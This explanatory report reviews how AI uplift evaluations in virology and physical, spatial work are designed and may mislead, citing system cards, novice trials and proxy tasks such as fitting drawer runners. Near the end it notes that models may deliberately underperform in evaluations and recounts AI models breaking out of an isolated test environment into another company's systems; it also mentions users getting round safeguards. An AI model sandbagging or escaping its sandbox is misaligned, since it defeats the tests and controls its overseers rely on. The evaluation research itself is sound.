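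The models didn't help on one task, a long virology design exercise in which the researchers gave all participants the key research paper. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because participants only had to read the paper, not search for it. If so, part of the gain on other tasks came from finding information, and someone who already has the right papers would gain less.

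Surprisingly, novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone. They were losing correct answers between the model's response and their own submission. On a test of molecular biology methods, novices with models scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%.

Caution seems to have lowered novices' scores, though they had good reason to be careful. Around 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, but people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Verifying helps only if you can tell a good answer from a bad one, and novices weren't very good at this. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

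The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Some people may get more from a model by working with it for hours than a single question would reveal. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant on each. The researchers also stopped collecting data on it early because a few people found some of the questions posted in full online.

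### Biologists writing plans

Anthropic also asks trained biologists to write long plans with a model's help, because multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could put a whole procedure together. In a test reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates or similar training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

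| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The average plan written with Mythos Preview avoided 76% of the critical failures, but even the best plan contained two, so none of them would have worked. Similarly, the machining plans passed 98% of the checks and still ruined the part. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, although five runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

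These groups were small. People with Opus 4.5 had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three, which may be why the newer Opus 4.6 appears to have done worse. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker, rather than the tools available today.

A later exercise tested whether a model can substitute for a specialist. For the Mythos 5.1 system card, biologists worked with people skilled at using AI models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

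Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That may be right, but the result could also mean that a specialist's advantage doesn't show up well in a written plan. The specialists did notice that several of the resistance genes conflicted, which the model had failed to flag. A grader could easily miss such a conflict in a written plan, though it would be obvious in the field once the plants were dying.

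Anthropic's newest trials used Mythos 5.2. According to the November system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two exercises, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. The model evidently saved a great deal of desk work, but it didn't produce a plan that experts thought would succeed, and feasibility scores were no higher than 3 out of 10.

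### Why the scores may be too high

The person who writes a test question has already done much of the work that a novice would find hard. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, Cai (2025) explains that the virology questions describe a scenario, supply the necessary information and ask which factors to change. Someone in a real lab has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them clearly to the model.

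Written laboratory questions can hide weak spatial reasoning because an expert has already looked at the scene and described it in words. They are a bit like the text grids that helped Claude models solve mazes. A model can do very well on such questions and still be poor at reading the scene for itself.

When Anthropic asked its own STEM Fellows to try planning with Mythos 5.1, the Fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. Someone without that knowledge, such as a film graduate, wouldn't know what to ask the same model.

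Graders also tend to see a model at its best, because models are best at producing fluent, confident text. Testers of Mythos 5.1 reported that its first plans were optimistic and that it told users practical obstacles weren't an issue until someone challenged it. It made scale errors of about a factor of ten, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. A grader with a good rubric may also catch them, but only if the rubric's author anticipated them.

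Finally, nobody has to carry out the answer. Anthropic notes that a large gap between plan and execution would remain even if a virology plan earned a perfect score. The time savings shrink for the same reason. Suppose that a project needs 15 days of planning and 150 days in the laboratory. If a model cuts the planning to 2 days, the whole project falls from 165 days to 152, a saving of about 8%. (The 150 is made up, but the point holds whenever laboratory work takes most of the time.)

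Many of the 153 novices in the laboratory trial used the same mid-2025 models as the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study, but any gain in the laboratory was much smaller. The physical work may not explain the whole difference, because the laboratory participants knew more science to begin with. Still, the fourfold gain measured on screen seems unlikely to have carried over fully to laboratory work.

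### Why the scores may be too low

Most of these tests give the model one attempt. Cai acknowledges that the virology test measures only single-turn conversations, so the model gets no feedback on its answer. A real user can report that the advice didn't work, send another photograph and try again for weeks. This feedback should help most with problems that show up quickly, and less with the kind of DNA error that a beginner discovers days later.

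A test question also comes with a fixed picture, so the model can't ask for a closer view or another angle, as it could if a user were taking photos with a phone. Tools can help even more than another photo. Claude Fable 5.1's score for rebuilding mechanical parts nearly doubled when it could run code and crop the images. A low score on a picture question may therefore understate what the model could do for a user who gave it software tools and a camera. The teams working with Mythos 5.2 also reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, which may have limited their plans.

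Refusals lower some scores too. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%. Both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Suppose a model answers 65 questions out of 100 and gets 70% of those right. It scores 45.5% if refusals count as wrong answers and 70% if the tester ignores them. Its real knowledge is probably somewhere in between, unless it refused the easiest questions. SecureBio also found that some of GPT-5.5's refusals contained part of the answer, so a refusal can still give the user some help.

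Developers avoid much of the problem of refusals by testing model versions without safeguards. SecureBio ran the virology test on GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and the model refused none of the questions. Refusals therefore give little reason to think the latest virology scores are too low, though they still distort comparisons with some older models.

Studies of users can also understate AI's help because of how novices use models. If a group scores 25.3% with help from a model that could have scored 49.2% alone, a more practised group should do better with the same model. Some of that skill is easy to learn, since just copying the best model's answers would have nearly doubled the group's score, though a novice wouldn't necessarily know which model was best.

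### Three different mistakes

An evaluator who wants to correct a misleading result has to know what went wrong with it, because the remedies are different.

A text-based evaluation may measure the wrong skill. A question about why cells are dying tests knowledge of cells, and a high score doesn't show that a model could guide someone's hands or tell from a photograph that a plate is the wrong way round. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, even if experts wrote them carefully. Measuring the wrong skill usually overstates how useful a model is for physical work, but it can also understate it, because a model that fails at picturing a room might still help someone standing in it.

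A test can also measure the right skill badly. Anthropic plans to retire an automated DNA design test and worries that its grader may reject some valid designs and pass others that wouldn't function. Refusals, strict marking and small groups are also measurement problems. Such problems could make a score too high or too low, but better grading and larger samples can fix them.

A sound test can also mislead if someone applies its result to the wrong kind of user. A model can beat every expert on the virology test without making its user an expert, as the novices who scored below the models show. The plans that biologists wrote with Mythos Preview don't show what a film graduate could have written, or what a virologist who had done the procedure many times could have added.

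Ignoring safeguards leads to a version of this mistake. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which approved organisations can use with fewer restrictions. A test without safeguards estimates how much help an approved biologist, or someone who gets round the safeguards, could get, but overestimates the help available to an ordinary user.

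It is hard to say how much safeguards cause a score to overstate AI's help to ordinary users. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts in a SecureBio test after its limited release, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure dates from 2025 and comes from what people wrote about their work, not from a direct test of the safeguards. But it suggests that scores are still relevant to ordinary users despite safeguards.

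### Which way the error runs

The direction depends on the user, the work and the kind of test, so no single correction would suit every score.

| User and setting | Likely error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novice working by hand in a laboratory | Written scores overstate the help | Fairly high |
| Novice working on a computer | Scores for models alone overstate the help that unpractised users get | Moderate |
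| Specialist with a laboratory | Grades for written plans may understate the help | Low |
| Skilled group with automated equipment | Tests without tools understate the help with routine tasks | Moderate |
| Anyone who needs help with shape, position or fit | Unknown | None |

The case that text-based evaluations overstate AI's help is strongest for novices in a laboratory, because the written results can be compared with a physical trial. But the trial can't show how large the overstatement is, especially for today's models. If newer models make fewer mistakes that a beginner can't catch, the gap between written and physical results should shrink.

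When novices work on a computer, the problem lies as much with them as with the test. Models working alone outscored novices using models on most of the tests that allowed a comparison. This gap may not last, because people are still learning when to trust a model, and an agent that does the whole job gives the user fewer chances to make mistakes.

It is harder to judge whether text-based evaluations overstate or understate AI's help to specialists. A grader who finds two critical failures in a plan has to fail it, but a specialist might notice and fix both, so the grade would understate the plan's value to them. However, describing a model as "better than every expert" overstates how good it would be as a colleague. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them meaningful time. One of the three chemistry experts gave it 0, while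 the other two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed a person's judgment. Without a laboratory trial of experienced people, any conclusion about whether the evaluations overstate or understate AI's help to them rests on opinions and a plausible argument.

There is more evidence about AI's help with automated equipment, because a model's program has run successfully on a real laboratory robot. A test made up only of questions would miss this kind of help. But the procedure was routine, so the result may not extend to unusual work.

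Evaluators can't use written tests to estimate how much or how little AI helps with problems of shape, position and fit, because a model could score high on them whether it interprets a cluttered bench well or can't tell left from right.

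## How should evaluators test spatial and embodied skills?

Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure five skills separately: finding information, planning, troubleshooting, doing the physical work and recovering from failure. A weakness in any of these skills can stop a project. The table illustrates each skill with a harmless job, fitting a drawer into a flat-pack cabinet.

| Skill | Test | What a low score suggests |
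|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Identify the runner, the metal strip the drawer slides on | Missing knowledge |
| Planning | Put the steps in an order that works | Poor foresight |
| Troubleshooting | Explain from a photograph why the drawer sticks | Missing knowledge, or trouble reading the picture |
| Physical execution | Fit the drawer | Lack of manual skill, or unclear instructions |
| Recovery from failure | Refit an upside-down runner without ruining the screw holes | Trouble adapting once something has gone wrong |

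Written tests can cover information, planning and much of troubleshooting. To test execution, evaluators need a person or a robot to carry out the task, and to test recovery they need a task that has already gone wrong.

Giving a model the chance to recover from a mistake isn't enough, because the model may not take it. Kaesberg and colleagues let models undo moves in one version of their grid puzzles, but GPT-OSS 120B rarely went back. It reached the end of 94% of the puzzles, up from 85% without the option, but the share it solved correctly fell by 5.8 percentage points. To measure recovery, an evaluator could start every model or person with the same mistake, such as a runner already installed upside down.

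### Partial progress and tools

When few people finish a job, the completion rate shows little about where the others got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. For example, someone who couldn't build the cabinet would get a finished one to fit the drawer into. In their own pilot, though, anyone who failed one day's work couldn't go straight on to the next.

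Evaluators still need to test the whole job, because the chances of failure compound across segments, as they did in the mazes and machining plans. They also need intermediate milestones early enough to separate people who have made a good start from people who have barely begun. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each laboratory task, but the milestones came too late to do this.

Evaluators should report the tools, time and number of attempts allowed alongside every score. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, advise researchers to choose these conditions in advance and, where possible, to vary them. Evaluators should also report the model version. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model started refusing more requests while the team was designing its study, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

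### The same problem in different forms

In a paired design, a model gets the same problem in several forms, and the differences between its scores help to locate the weakness. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave models maths problems as text and as pictures of that text. In another version, the model copied out the words in the picture and then worked from its own copy. This splits the loss into two parts:

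text score − picture score = (text score − copy score) + (copy score − picture score)

The difference between text and copy measures how much the model loses by misreading the picture. The difference between copy and picture measures how much it loses by reasoning directly from the picture, even if it can read the words.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, scored 50.9% when given problems as text, 39.9% when given them as pictures, and 52.9% when given its own transcriptions of the pictures. So it could read the problems but reasoned worse from pictures. Stronger models have a smaller gap. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from pictures.

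Lau and colleagues also report that 92% of another model's wrong answers were on problems it had copied correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model copied about 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its mistakes were bound to be among those. It also got about a quarter of the problems wrong even when given them as plain text.

Pictures of words don't test spatial skill, because they have no shapes to reason about. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) comes closer to testing it. It compared pictures of the same grids, with the filled squares drawn either as text characters or as solid blocks. Models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed squares and false reports, were 34 to 54 points lower with the blocks. Their accuracy with the blocks was 60–73%, which is poor because most squares were empty. Calling every square empty would have scored 58–89%,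 depending on the grid.

Changing the format can also change things the evaluator didn't mean to test. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much less working when a problem came as a picture, and attributed the gap to this. Lau and colleagues, however, ruled out answer length as an explanation for their own results. Evaluators should therefore record how much a model writes in each version. They can also check whether the mere presence of a picture affects scores by adding blank pictures to a text problem. In *TokenSwap* (2026), this changed scores by no more than one percentage point.

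### An example with invented scores

To study help with physical work, evaluators can add a version with tools and a version in which someone acts on the model's advice. Suppose they photograph 100 half-built cabinets and ask where the next runner goes and which way up. The model answers from an expert's written description, from its own description of the photograph, from the photograph itself, and from the photograph with tools for zooming and measuring. Then novices fit the runners with the model's help, and pass if the drawer closes. All of these scores are invented:

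| Version of the task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's description | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model's own description | 58% | 88% | 89% |
| Photograph | 55% | 65% | 88% |
| Photograph with tools | 84% | 68% | 90% |
| Novice with the model and its tools | 78% | 62% | 45% |

All three models know how to fit a runner, since they score 90% when an expert describes the cabinet.

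Model A loses 35 points when it gets the photograph instead. Of these, 32 come from misreading the photograph (90 − 58) and 3 from reasoning about it (58 − 55). Tools recover 29 points, so a user with the right software could avoid most of the loss.

Model B loses 25 points, but only 2 of them come from misreading the photograph. Zooming in hardly helps because the model could already make out what the photograph showed. A user could raise its score to 88% by asking it to describe the photograph first. An evaluator who tested the model only on the photograph would miss this gain and underestimate its ability.

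Model C makes almost no mistakes with photographs, but novices who use it succeed only 45% of the time. To find out why, the evaluators need two more groups of novices, one with only the internet and one with a skilled assembler on a video call. Suppose 40% of the internet group succeed. If 48% of the assembler group succeed, manual skill is probably the obstacle. If 85% do, the model can work out the answer but doesn't explain it well enough for novices to use.

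Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and the two together. A chatbot can't fit a runner by itself, so in the model-alone test a skilled person could carry out its instructions exactly. A robot could also do this, but a trained robot may supply much of the skill itself, so evaluators should also test the robot without the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift with a ratio like the risk ratio in the Active Site trial. The ratio is 78 ÷ 40 = 1.95 for Model A and 45 ÷ 40 = 1.13 for Model C. If nobody succeeds without AI, a single lucky success with AI makes the ratio infinite, so evaluators should also report the number of successes with and without AI.

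Small differences in such a table could easily be due to chance. Suppose a model gets 10 cabinets right from the description but wrong from the photograph, and another 5 the other way round. That is a 5-point difference, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

People remember a task they have already done, so having them repeat it with the model isn't a fair test of how much the model helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon dealt with this in a study of written plans about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some people planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Others worked for one day, either with or without it. The first-day plans show how much the model helps people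 start from nothing, and the revisions show how much it helps them improve existing work. But nobody spent a second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

### Choosing a harmless task

Romero-Severson and colleagues list five qualities of a good proxy task, in order of importance. It should be safe, hard enough to reveal a difference, representative of the work in question, divisible into segments, and possible to score objectively. A safe task has to stay harmless when beginners make likely mistakes, and a representative one has to use equipment that the person of concern could plausibly get.

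A task that few novices can finish alone but most can finish with a good teacher is a better choice than the recommended kind, which almost nobody can finish without AI. Any success with AI stands out on the harder task, but evaluators learn little if hardly anyone finishes with AI either, as in the Active Site trial. To make an easy task harder, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest adding a time limit or a hidden fault. For the cabinet, the fault could be a left-hand runner in a bag labelled "right".

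Agents that control machines need extra precautions. CSIS recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. A robot test should have a physical stop button and no connection to outside networks.

### Does the harmless task predict anything?

To check directly whether a harmless task predicts performance on a harmful one, evaluators would have to run the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking predictions among harmless tasks first. Researchers would rate each task on features such as the expertise, tools and time it needs, then test whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. For example, they could check whether the models that help people most with cabinets also help them most with bicycles.

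This is a sensible plan, but none of the 18 features in the example is explicitly about spatial or manual skill. A task that needs steady hands could therefore look very similar to one that doesn't.

Their standards also vary. In one place, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In another, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Their formula for the chance that a proxy is valid uses illustrative values. With those values, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid, so evaluators would need to estimate the values from real data.

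Even if this works well, inferring harmful capabilities from harmless tasks still requires judgment. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggests asking specialists and decision-makers before a study how good the proxy is and what they would conclude from each possible result. This makes it harder for people to dismiss a task as unrealistic only after seeing a result they dislike. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected before the laboratory trial served a similar purpose.

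### What to publish

Readers need to know the model version, tools, time limit, number and background of participants, pass mark and overall results. They don't need the hidden test questions, full transcripts or an account of which advice would help most with a dangerous task. Evaluators can share more with government institutes and vetted auditors, which Paskov and colleagues call tiered access.

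Keeping basic details of a study's design secret goes too far, because it protects nobody. One of their interviewees complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote a plan.

An outside board can help decide what is safe to publish. For the Active Site trial, experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publication and approved it. Two funders, including the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the board. They had no authority over the trial's design, but a board without funders would look more independent.

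### Slow trials and scarce staff

Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR:

- Trials are too slow to fit between the end of a model's training and its release.
- Skilled staff are scarcer than money.
- Studies of other threats, such as teams of experts, will be harder to design.
- Trials can mislead too, so they shouldn't replace all other tests.
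- Companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A team of four spent more than a year on the Active Site trial. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months, separately from releases, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

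This works only if companies can act on bad news. They can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between Righetti's estimates for the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), so a trial isn't unusually expensive. It is harder to find people who can run a laboratory study, teach participants to use new models and search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. Righetti notes that giving participants another model adds little cost. But comparing two models requires enough people to use each.

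The number of people a trial needs depends heavily on the smallest effect that would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting that effect, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, detecting a fivefold increase would take about 55 people per group, and detecting a doubling would take more than 500. A doubling could matter if many people might attempt something very harmful, so a trial designed around a fivefold effect could miss a serious risk.

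Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to build cheaper tests. Researchers would find the moments when AI helped or misled people, recreate them with text, video and sound, and test each new model on them. This seems especially promising for spatial skills, because a photograph can easily recreate a moment when someone was unsure which way round a part went.

Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and use a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores. That may work eventually, but there have been only a few physical trials to fit the model to. A model with as many benchmarks as trials could fit every past result perfectly and still predict the next one badly.

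### Why experts are hard to compare

Novices are fairly easy to compare because none of them can do the task at the start, but experts start with different knowledge. If evaluators split ten experts into two groups and one expert has done a nearly identical job before, that person could decide the result.

Experts are also scarce and expensive. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues about using law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Many experts may already use AI at work, so a group without it would be working in an unfamiliar way. Success is also harder to define because a new design has no known correct answer to compare it with.

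Clear rules for who can take part would help. Gupta and colleagues required biology novices to have passed at least one relevant college course but to have no degree in the field. A study of experts could record which procedures each person has done and how often.

Researchers could also test each expert both with and without AI. For example, furniture restorers could each repair two unfamiliar chairs, using AI on either the first or the second, chosen at random. This keeps many differences between people from affecting the comparison, though restorers may learn something from the first chair that helps with the second.

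When a company introduces an AI tool to its engineers in stages, researchers can compare those who get it early with those still waiting, as an interviewee suggested to Paskov and colleagues. This could provide many skilled participants cheaply, but the comparison would be biased if the company's best engineers got the tool first.

### How to read a failed test

When a model fails a test, the result is reassuring only about the model, tools, users and date tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single study as evidence about one configuration of these, not about AI in general. The result also may not apply to other tasks, because AI that doesn't help people follow one route to a goal might still help them follow another.

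A result of "no significant difference" also doesn't show that AI had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect they could tolerate and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. By that standard, the Active Site trial ruled out a fivefold effect but not a doubling.

Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a strict significance level of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, which guards against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues use the usual 0.05 and are more willing to accept false alarms, because overlooking a dangerous model would be worse. Their approach makes more sense for decisions about safeguards.

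Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models may underperform on purpose during evaluations, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill.

A developer who relies on a model's failure on a test therefore needs a margin and a date for retesting. Suppose a score of 60% on a spatial test would be worrying and a model scores 40%. The best score on a test of finding mistakes in badly assembled furniture rose by roughly 5 points a month in the ten months to September 2026. At that pace, the 20-point margin would last about four months.

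Progress can also be sudden. Claude's score on the harder version of BenchCAD rose by 39 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, so a single release could use up the whole margin. Evaluators should therefore retest when a new model is released, even if the next scheduled test is months away. They should also retest when a new tool becomes available, because software that measures distances in photographs, for example, could make an unchanged model much more useful.
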